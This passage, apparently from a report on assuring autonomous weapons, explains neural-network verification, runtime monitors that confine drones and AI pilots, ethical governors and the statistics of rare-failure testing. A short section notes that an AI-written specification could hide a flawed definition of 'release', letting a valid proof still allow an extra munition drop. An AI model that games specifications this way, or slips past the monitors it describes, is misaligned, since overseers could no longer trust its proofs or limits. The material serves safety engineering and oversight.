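Suppose *y* is a steering command and the engineers need to show that it never exceeds 1.2. The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of each quantity through the network. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The other term has the same range, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the 1.2 limit, because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they were independent. They can't both reach 1 at once, since the first does so only when *x*₂ is 0 and the second only when *x*₂ is 1.

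A better method keeps track of the inputs. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never exceeds the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Replacing each ReLU with this line gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 = *x*₁ + 1/2 ≤ 1.5.

This time *x*₂ cancels out and the bound is tighter, but it is still above 1.2. To do better, the engineers can split the problem into cases, according to whether the quantity inside each ReLU is positive:

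| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | Output *y* | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 1 |
| Positive | Zero or negative | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 |
| Zero or negative | Positive | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

So *y* is never more than 1, and the command is always within its limit. No smaller upper bound holds, because *y* is 1 whenever *x*₁ is 1. These bounds don't give the exact output for particular inputs. The output is 0 when both inputs are 0.5, and it is 0.6 when the inputs are 0.8 and 0.4.

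Each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by ninety zeros. Practical tools use straight-line bounds wherever those are good enough and split into cases only when necessary.

Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Seven tools appear in the final ranking of Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, with one called α,β-CROWN in first place. It won again in July 2026 against twelve others, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of its 2026 results:

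| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The original proofs about ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Transformers are hard because they use more complicated functions than ReLU, but the designers of the transformer benchmark also made it harder by removing the easy cases and allowing only 100 seconds for each of the rest.

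The statements also vary in how much they cover. A statement about ACAS Xu covers a whole range of encounters, while one about VGGNet16 covers a single photograph and small changes to some or all of its pixels, so 18 such proofs give no information about a nineteenth photograph. α,β-CROWN could not prove even this kind of local statement in any of the 45 cases for the traffic-sign networks, the best of which correctly identified 96 per cent of German signs in tests. The discussion of adversaries covers how much proofs about altered images are worth against a deliberate opponent.

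The tools also make mistakes. A tool that reports a statement as false has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers can check by running the network on it. They have no such check when a tool reports a statement as true, and they accept the answer unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 statements about transformers, far more than the overall winner. But that benchmark contained few if any false statements that could have exposed a faulty prover, and the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers elsewhere. Even α,β-CROWN lost points for one wrong answer, on a benchmark whose designers had planted hidden counterexamples.

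Many of these tools also model the arithmetic with exact real numbers, whereas the computer running the network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues note that results for cases very close to the limit may differ between machines. If engineers also bound the rounding error, they can leave a margin for it, as the gap between 1 and 1.2 did for the steering command.

### The missing specification

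Katz and colleagues could state their property because the inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities. "Directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft" is a range of distances, angles and speeds. For a camera, the inputs are the brightness values of pixels, and a colour image of a thousand pixels by a thousand has about three million of them. The desired statement about the drone is that the recognition score stays below 0.95 for every image outside *T*, the set of images that show a tank. The limit on the score is easy to write and resembles the statements that competition tools already handle, but nobody has a formula for *T*.

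If somebody had an exact formula for *T*, the drone could use it to recognise tanks and would not need a neural network. People train networks because they can recognise a tank but cannot define one in terms of pixels. A collection of labelled photographs cannot replace the formula, because it leaves out almost every image the drone might receive. A second network could serve as the definition, but then a proof would show only that the two networks agree, and both might misclassify the same bus.

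The difficulty is much smaller for some sensors. A radar-seeking munition compares signals by features such as frequency and the interval between pulses, so an engineer can write "never attack a signal outside these ranges" as a formula and try to prove it. Validation is still needed to check whether every signal inside the ranges comes from a hostile radar.

"Civilian" is even harder to specify for a camera than "tank", because a civilian and a combatant can look alike and the difference may lie in what they are doing. Engineers can't take a definition from existing rules either. Fisher and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that verification tools could use. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must follow the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". The vehicle has to recognise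 a pedestrian in a sensor signal, decide to stop, and brake. Engineers might verify any one of these steps, but each has its own kind of model, and it is hard to combine the results into a claim about the whole vehicle.

### Proposed ways around it

One proposal is to verify only the decisions, as Dennis and colleagues do, and treat perception as a separate problem. This approach can cover rules that resemble ethics. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", which always picks the available action that violates them least. Engineers can verify that it picks correctly, but the agent relies on an outside source to label each action with the principles it would violate. If that source fails to label an attack on a particular vehicle as harmful to people, the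 agent can choose the attack and still satisfy everything the engineers proved.

Another approach is to write a contract that states how wrong the perception software may be, and to prove that the rest of the system behaves acceptably whenever the software meets the contract. For position, the contract could be "the error never exceeds 50 metres". For targets, it would have to limit the rate of errors. Suppose the chance that any given release is aimed at something other than a tank is at most one in a thousand. Since the drone can release no more than four munitions, the chance of at least one such error on a mission is at most four in a thousand. This holds even if the errors tend to occur together, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

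The proof supplies the limit of four and the addition. The figure of one in a thousand has to come from testing in conditions like the mission's. Engineers do something similar for conventional systems when they break down a requirement such as "less than one accident per million hours" into reliability requirements for sensors, actuators and controls. Leahy and colleagues say that this practice needs further development for autonomous systems, including ways to check that the component requirements together satisfy the original one.

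A more ambitious approach includes the camera's surroundings in the model. Engineers train a generator, a network that produces an artificial image from a few meaningful numbers, and connect it to the network they want to verify. The combined network has only those few inputs, so they can once again write down the property. In one 2026 benchmark, the inputs are an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, its heading error, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60 statements about how the steering network responds and refuted the other. In another, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance and a second network estimates that distance from the image. α,β-CROWN proved that the estimate stays close to the true distance in 8 cases, found errors in 12, and could not settle one.

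These proofs apply to the real system only if the generator can produce every image the real camera might record. A generator trained only on images of clean tanks in sunlight may never produce a tank covered in mud or netting, and is even less likely to produce an ice-cream van. A proof about the generator's images does not cover vehicles it cannot produce.

Engineers can also calculate images from measurements of a real place, which removes the need to trust a generator, but the resulting proofs have been extremely narrow. The competition includes networks that recognise objects in a room, and verifiers try to prove that a network's answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN proved this in 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers that distance in a fifth of a microsecond.

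### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs about software have traditionally required rare skills and a lot of time. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel with fewer than ten thousand lines of code, took roughly twenty person-years, with the main proof finished in 2009. AI is greatly reducing the work these proofs take. In two months, two researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to create Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions in the main part of the competition, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and had no penalties for wrong answers.

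When Vibecheck, an AI-written verifier, reports that a statement is true, the user has to trust Vibecheck's code. With a machine-checked proof, the user instead has to trust the proof checker, a separate program that confirms that each small logical step follows from the ones before. The checker can be short enough for experts to examine closely, and it does not matter whether a person or an AI found the steps. Ladner and colleagues would like future competitions to require proofs of this kind from every tool, so that nobody has to take the answer "true" on trust.

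Proofs that took little labor would answer Jilk's complaint that somebody has to redo the work whenever the code changes. A manufacturer could have AI produce a new proof for every software update, and an authority could run the checker itself before accepting the update. Engineers could also prove things that they now assume. One assumption in the argument about the release routine was that the recognition software cannot alter the counter. An operating system is supposed to keep programs out of each other's memory, so a proof about the operating system could turn that assumption into a theorem. The remaining assumptions would then be about the processor, the wiring and the release mechanism.

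But making proofs easier to produce cannot make up for a bad specification. Even if AI quickly proved that the drone never releases a munition outside its area, a munition released inside the area could still land outside it. AI might help people write a better rule, but somebody still has to decide what the rule is for. Automation also does not produce a formula for what a tank looks like or establish how strong the wind will be.

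If AI writes the specification as well, people have to read it especially carefully. Suppose the theorem states that the drone makes at most four releases, but a definition elsewhere counts a release only when a sensor confirms that the munition has left its rack. If the sensor fails, the drone could drop a fifth munition without contradicting the theorem. A proof checker would accept the proof because every step is valid, so a person would have to notice that the definition of "release" is wrong.

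## Enforcing limits while the weapon operates

The proof about the release routine worked because it examined only the small program between the recognition software and the munitions. Engineers can limit a vehicle's movement in much the same way, using a method called runtime assurance. They let complicated, unverified software fly the drone, and add a simple monitoring program that takes over when the drone is about to lose its last way of staying safe. This works only for limits that the monitor can enforce, so the drone must be able to measure whatever is being limited.

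### How the monitor chooses

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a design with three main parts. The primary controller carries out the mission, and may be a neural network or a human pilot. The backup controller performs a simple manoeuvre, such as turning away from a boundary. The runtime monitor switches between them by repeating these steps many times a second:

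1. The primary controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor uses a model of the drone to predict its position, speed and heading just after that action.
3. Starting from this predicted state, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre.
4. If the simulated manoeuvre stays within the limits, the monitor lets the proposed action through.
5. If it does not, the backup controller takes over immediately, while its manoeuvre still works.

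The monitor has to look ahead because a vehicle can be within its limits but already unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time.

Let *A* be the set of allowed states, and let φ(*t*, *x*) be the state the drone reaches if it starts in state *x* and follows the backup manoeuvre for *t* seconds. The safe set is

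*R* = { *x* : φ(*t*, *x*) ∈ *A* for every *t* ≥ 0 }.

A state is safe, and so belongs to *R*, if the drone could begin the backup manoeuvre there and never break a limit. The speeding car is in *A* but not in *R*. A drone that starts in *R* always stays in *R*, because the monitor only allows actions that lead to another state in *R*. If the monitor rejects an action, the drone follows the backup manoeuvre, which stays in *R* when it starts from a state in *R*.

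A computer can simulate a manoeuvre only for a finite time, so engineers pick a set of resting states that the backup controller can maintain indefinitely. The monitor checks that the manoeuvre reaches one of these states without breaking a limit on the way. For a car, the resting state can be standing still. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so designers often have it circle in a safe place. A drone with two hours of fuel can circle only temporarily, so its backup plan has to end on the ground, somewhere a landing or crash would hurt nobody, and the monitor has to act while the drone still has enough fuel to get there.

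None of these steps depends on how the primary controller chose its action, so the limit holds even if the network is badly trained or producing random commands. As with the release routine, the network must be unable to tamper with or bypass the monitor.

Hobbs and colleagues still warn against using runtime assurance as a substitute for any confidence in the primary controller. Suppose the monitor fails one in every thousand times the drone needs it. If the network needs correcting on one mission in a hundred, the drone will break its limit on about one mission in 100,000. If the network needs correcting ten times on every mission, the drone could break its limit on as many as one mission in a hundred.

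### Turning back at a boundary

Suppose a drone is flying straight towards the edge of its area at 40 metres a second. Its measured position may be wrong by up to 15 metres. The monitor and the controls together take one second to check the position and respond, during which the drone covers 40 metres. Turning away takes another 80 metres. The monitor must therefore act when the measured distance to the edge is at least

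15 + (40 × 1) + 80 = 135 metres.

A 135-metre margin inside the edges of a square ten kilometres on a side leaves about 95 per cent of the area free. A monitor that simulates the turn can allow even more, because a drone flying parallel to the edge needs much less room than one flying straight at it.

The margin grows quickly with speed. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the radius of a level turn as *v*²/(*g* tan θ), where *v* is speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the bank angle. At 60 metres a second and the same bank angle, the radius is 180 metres instead of 80, and the margin becomes 255 metres.

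Wind also increases the distance the drone needs. If a wind of 15 metres a second is blowing towards the edge, the drone covers 55 metres before it responds and then drifts during the turn, so it needs about 203 metres altogether. A monitor set to 135 metres, using a model that left out the wind, could work as designed and still let the drone cross the edge by as much as 68 metres.

The margin of 135 metres applies only to the drone, so its munitions still need the separate, wider margin for releases.

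Navigation failure is harder to handle. A drone that loses its satellite signal can estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but the error grows over time. If it grows by one metre per second, the margin after ten minutes is 735 metres. After about 81 minutes, the margin reaches the centre of the square and no position counts as safe, so the monitor has to send the drone to its landing place well before then. This works only if the drone detects that it has lost the signal. If an opponent supplies a false signal that looks genuine, the monitor will enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

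### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The primary controller is the human pilot, whose behaviour nobody can formally verify. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, Auto GCAS performs the manoeuvre itself.

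Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the program with 12 such saves, involving 13 pilots. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, three quarters of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of those. The saves are good evidence that the backup manoeuvre works in real emergencies, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the times Auto GCAS should have acted and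 did not.

The designers of the program that prevents collisions with the ground ranked that goal third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the program off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An army might likewise widen a weapon's limits or turn off its monitor if the monitor often blocked legitimate attacks.

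The two cases differ when a sensor fails. Auto GCAS does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, since bad navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This is reasonable because a pilot can still fly the aircraft. If the monitor on an autonomous weapon switched itself off after a sensor failure, nothing would enforce the limit. A safer default would be to block all further attacks and start the backup plan.

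### Machine-learning pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 on which the Air Force tests experimental flight software. AI programs began flying it in late 2022, and in September 2023 one of them fought mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. The Air Current reports that the aircraft has "safety trips", developed in the 1990s, that monitor more than 200 limits. When the X-62A approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, called the experience "disconcerting" because for a moment things still appear to be going wrong.

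The arrangement is useful in practice because the team doesn't have to understand the primary controller. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the team can fly an AI pilot, change it based on the data and fly the new version within hours, without safety or airworthiness problems.

Public information on interventions covers only those by the human pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the pilots never had to take control from the AI during the 21 missions before the dogfights, and Edwards Air Force Base states that they did not use the safety switch during the dogfights. Neither account gives the number of automatic trips, so readers cannot tell whether the AI never came near a limit or was often stopped by the trips.

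The Air Force also wanted the AI to follow rules about weapons. According to a Defense Department update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024), the team trained and tested the AI pilots to comply with combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and "clear avenues of fire". Training and testing provide evidence that an AI pilot usually follows a rule, but a working monitor would stop it from breaking the rule.

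In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62A. It enforced a boundary on the ground, a minimum and maximum altitude, and a limit on acceleration forces. Its backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which satisfied both the boundary and altitude limits. Guardrails mixed the pilot's commands with the backup controller's, gradually giving the backup more weight as the aircraft neared a limit.

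A human flew the aircraft in all 14 tests and deliberately tried to break the limits, in one case repeatedly over ten minutes. Guardrails kept the aircraft inside the boundary and between the altitude limits every time. Acceleration briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. A small safety margin could have prevented this.

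A determined human is a good stand-in for a badly behaved AI, but may not find every weakness the AI would. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes tests of a related monitor with a neural network as the pilot, though only in a simulation of the X-62A.

More recent flights have given AI pilots live sensor data. In April 2026, the AI pilots used an infrared sensor to find and intercept another aircraft. DefenseScoop (2026) reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that a parallel programme tested "enhanced safety rules" for keeping autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, but gives no results.

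### Current practice

Engineers still disagree about how a monitor should intervene. A switch replaces the primary controller's command entirely, while a filter changes it as little as possible. Hobbs and colleagues recommended filters in 2021 as a way to avoid chatter, in which control flips rapidly back and forth near a limit. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter and the amount of computation required as problems with one common type of filter. It also describes blended designs, such as Guardrails, as hard to verify, and favours switching where computing power is scarce. Computing power would usually be scarce on a small munition.

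Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, combine a monitor of this kind, which they call a guardrail, with a watchdog. The watchdog is a statistical model that estimates how well a neural network will soon perform and whether it is operating in conditions unlike those in its training. They tested the approach on a network that pointed a small satellite's sensor, which had to stay within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the two requirements conflicted, and the network turned the sensor away from its target to avoid the Sun. In the flight data, the watchdog's performance forecast began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier.

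The paper leaves the guardrail's performance to future work, so the flight is evidence that the network and the watchdog work, but not that the guardrail can enforce limits. On a weapon, a watchdog's warning could be a useful reason to stop and call a person, but the watchdog would not guarantee anything. It might fail to warn about a bus that closely resembled the tanks in the training data.

### The ethical governor

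In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a similar design to enforce the laws of war. An "ethical governor" would sit between the software that proposes an attack and the mechanism that carries it out.

The governor first checks the proposed attack against rules derived from the law and the commander's orders. It permits an attack only if no rule forbids it and at least one rule requires it. The governor then estimates how much harm different munitions and aiming points would cause to civilians, and looks for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm. It blocks the attack if even the best combination would cause more harm than the target's military value justifies. Broman and Finckenberg-Broman (2022), in *Weaponized Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Laws of Armed Conflict (LOAC)*, infer from Arkin's writing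 that he wants international law, not the military or the designers, to determine the rules.

Engineers could verify the governor's logic with the methods already described, but the proof would be about the governor's estimate of the harm, and the governor would still need a way to obtain that estimate.

If the camera shows one person near the target, the governor may estimate one injury and permit the attack, even though four more people are inside a building, out of the camera's view. A census might give the average number of residents, but not how many are at home that afternoon. Scouts could count the people going in, but their count would soon be out of date. None of these sources has a known maximum error, unlike the drone's position, which is known to within 15 metres.

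The governor's source of information also has to be independent of the software it checks. If the recognition software mistakes a bus for a tank, a governor that relies on the same software will make the same mistake. The boundary monitor avoids this problem if it measures position separately from the software it checks.

People have to assign military value, because sensors could not distinguish the truck carrying spare parts from the one carrying blankets. But their judgements can go out of date. Suppose staff officers give a bridge a high value in the morning because an enemy column is about to cross it. By noon, the column has crossed and destroying the bridge would achieve very little, but the governor still has the morning's figure.

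Broman and Finckenberg-Broman quote Bonnie Docherty's objection that nobody could program a robot in advance to assess proportionality in every situation. They reply that the same is true of soldiers, who often do not know the reasons for an order or its consequences. This is a fair point about soldiers, but the governor still lacks the information it needs. They themselves call the information available to the weapon a serious "Achilles' heel", and suggest designing weapons to control who provides data and how. That could help keep out forged data, but genuine reports can also be outdated or wrong.

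The governor is most convincing where a legal rule can be turned into a limit on position. If a commander supplies the coordinates of every known hospital, the governor can block attacks near them, just as a monitor enforces a boundary. The list still has to be correct. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade while American databases still listed its old address.

### Abort and self-deactivation

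Another safeguard is a person who can order the weapon to stop. The X-62A's safety pilot sits in the aircraft, but someone supervising a munition may be many kilometres away and depend on a radio link. If the video and the stop order each take one second to arrive, and the operator takes four seconds to notice a problem and press a button, a munition diving at 100 metres a second travels 600 metres before it receives the order.

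The designers also have to choose what happens when the link fails. If the weapon continues until somebody orders it to stop, that order can't reach it once the link is lost. The alternative is to let the weapon attack only while it keeps receiving permission, so that losing the link stops the attacks. If each permission lasts five seconds, for instance, the weapon can't begin an attack more than five seconds after the last permission arrives. This bound is clear, but it lets an opponent stop the weapon by jamming the link, so armed forces have a reason to prefer a weapon that continues until ordered to stop.

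A weapon can deactivate itself without a communications link. A timer can disable it after a set period, with a battery that runs down as a backup. The 1996 protocol on mines to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons limits how often such a combination may fail. At most 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. If exactly 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves, the backup may fail in only one in a hundred of those.

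These figures limit how long the mines remain active but don't make them harmless. A mine that destroys itself may injure somebody nearby, and one that only deactivates leaves explosive in the ground. An airborne munition poses a further problem because it must come down somewhere.

### When no harmless state is left

Runtime assurance works only if the backup controller can reach a safe state. A satellite can often turn its solar panels towards the Sun and wait for instructions. A drone that has not released its munition can keep it and fly away. A munition a few seconds from impact may have no harmless option.

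Suppose the munition diving at 100 metres a second can injure people within 50 metres of where it lands, and would have to land 90 metres to one side of its target to spare a group of bystanders. It takes one second to respond and can then accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, so it needs three more seconds to move 90 metres (½ × 20 × 3² = 90). The manoeuvre therefore has to begin at least four seconds, or 400 metres, before impact. If the distant operator has to give the order, the bystanders must be visible six seconds before that, when the munition is a kilometre away. In either case, the place 90 metres to the side must also be empty.

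After that point, the remaining choices may only reduce the harm. Disarming the warhead could prevent an explosion, but a heavy object would still hit the ground at high speed and leave an unexploded warhead behind. Detonating it in the air might protect the people at the target but scatter fragments over others. No state is in *R* any longer, so a monitor that can only choose a safe manoeuvre has no options left. Designers have to rank the bad outcomes in advance, and the ranking depends on who is below the weapon.

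The monitor can do more if it makes its last check before the munition passes the point of no return. That check has to cover everything that could reach the danger area, which extends 50 metres from the aiming point, in the final four seconds. A car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 60 metres in that time, so the monitor should check for vehicles within 110 metres of the aiming point. If it finds none, and no vehicle moves faster than 15 metres a second, none can be in the danger area at impact. This assumes that the munition lands where it was aimed and that the camera detects every vehicle, including any parked under trees.

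Holding fire can cause harm. If a monitor stops a warship's close-in gun, the incoming missile may hit the ship, and shells already fired will keep going. Before switching on automatic mode, the crew has to decide whether an uncertain reading should stop the gun or let it fire.

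## What testing can show about rare failures

Some of the guarantees described so far depend on an error rate that nobody can prove. One example is the assumption that the drone's recognition software errs on no more than one release in a thousand. Engineers have to estimate the rate by running trials and counting the errors. A good weapon makes so few errors that a test series may end without any, and the engineers then have to work out what they can conclude about the error rate.

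### A test series without failures

A false attack is an attack on an object outside the permitted class, such as a bus. Suppose the drone has an unknown probability *p* of making a false attack on each use. If the trials are independent, the chance of no false attacks in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A drone with a false-attack rate of 1 per cent has a 55 per cent chance of completing 60 trials without a false attack, so that result is weak evidence against a 1 per cent rate. At a rate of 5 per cent, the chance is only 4.6 per cent.

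After *n* trials without a failure, statisticians by convention rule out any failure rate *p* that would give such a series less than a 5 per cent chance. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) finds the highest remaining rate by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

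| Trials without a false attack | Highest rate not ruled out | False attacks per thousand uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

The last column gives upper limits, not forecasts. A drone that passes 60 trials may never make a false attack, but the trials do not rule out a rate of 49 false attacks per thousand uses. The 95 per cent confidence applies to the method. If an authority set limits this way for many weapons, at most one limit in twenty would be below the weapon's true rate.

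Showing that the recognition software errs on no more than one release in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 releases without an error. Showing one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or more than four years at twenty a day. Published test series for autonomous flight are much shorter. The Guardrails monitor kept the X-62A inside its boundary in all 14 tests. If those had been independent trials under ordinary conditions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent. The pilot was trying to break the limits, so the tests were probably more informative than that figure suggests, but nobody can say by how much.

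One false attack in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6, and getting back to 1 per cent takes about 470 trials in total with no second failure. The testers also have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 300 but intend to continue to 473 if they see exactly one false attack, a drone with a true rate of 1 per cent can pass at either point, and its chance of passing rises from about 5 per cent to 7.5.

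Tests can also reject weapons that meet the required rate. A drone whose true rate of false attacks is exactly one in 10,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without one. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a rate of about one in 285,000. A manufacturer therefore has to build a weapon with a far lower rate than the one it wants to demonstrate, or pay for a longer series of trials that allows some failures.

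### Extremely low rates

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago, because civil aviation requires much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

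Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined ways to shorten the wait. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program they studied, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent to below 0.1 per cent over the first six faults. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in a real command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find the frequent faults early, so the remaining ones are rare and each repair improves reliability less.

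Another idea is to build several versions of the software and have them vote. If two recognition programs each mistake 1 per cent of buses for tanks, and the drone attacks only when both identify a tank, the expected rate is one mistake in 10,000 only if the programs err independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

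Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for every version of a program. Suppose 2 per cent of buses are caked in mud, and each of two programs mistakes half of the muddy buses for tanks but none of the clean ones. Each program then errs on 1 per cent of all buses. Even if their errors on muddy buses are independent, both programs err on a quarter of those buses, or 0.5 per cent of the total, which is fifty times the 0.01 per cent obtained by multiplying their overall error rates. The second program still halves the number of mistakes, but to claim more than that, engineers have to test the two together, which again takes a great many trials.

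Few people would demand a one-in-a-billion failure rate from a weapon. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because armed forces accept complicated technology in return for protection from the enemy. Even much less strict limits can be impractical to test. An ordinary test programme can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a hundred, but demonstrating one in a thousand is expensive, and one in 10,000 is rarely feasible with live trials alone.

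### What the calculation assumes

All these figures depend on the trials being independent. Suppose a team spreads its 300 test runs over 30 mornings, flying ten runs each morning over the same vehicles in the same light. If low sun interferes with the camera, it may do so on all ten runs. In the worst case, the runs on any one morning always succeed or fail together, so the team effectively has only 30 trials, and the limit rises from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

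The weapon also has to stay the same throughout the trials. If the drone attacks a bus on its 250th trial and engineers retrain the network, the earlier trials tested a different program. Fifty clean trials of the new one support a limit no lower than 5.8 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse it might make the program. An engineer who can show that the change affected only one small part may be able to keep some of the earlier evidence, but retraining can alter every weight in a network. The same difficulty arises when a weapon changes after it enters service.

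The hardest requirement to meet is that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 285 of the 300 clean trials took place in open country and only 15 in villages, because villages are harder to arrange on a test range, but half of all real missions will be over villages. Fifteen clean trials cannot rule out a false-attack rate of 18 per cent in villages, so the overall rate could be 9 per cent even if the drone never makes a mistake in open country. The overall rate also depends on how many false targets the drone meets, and an opponent may choose the conditions in which the drone performs worst.

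*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023) argues that this last requirement is exceptionally hard to meet for AI-enabled weapons, because people cannot anticipate all the conditions in which the weapons will operate. It recommends repeating parts of the testing whenever a weapon moves to a new environment. That is sensible, but it requires someone to recognize when an environment is new, and a change in the local style of bus may be less obvious than a move from desert to forest.

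### Bringing in earlier evidence

Testers usually know something about a weapon before they test it. They may have years of experience with an earlier model, or know that the developer's previous products worked well. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before the tests, and updates it with the results.

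Littlewood and Strigini apply this to a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. With a standard form of prior, described by two numbers *a* and *b*, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

[(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)]ᵃ.

For an analyst with no prior knowledge, they set *a* to 1 and *b* to 0. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing then has a 91 per cent chance of running for another 100, but only a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000. Testing a program for a given time therefore gives good grounds for confidence only over a much shorter time.

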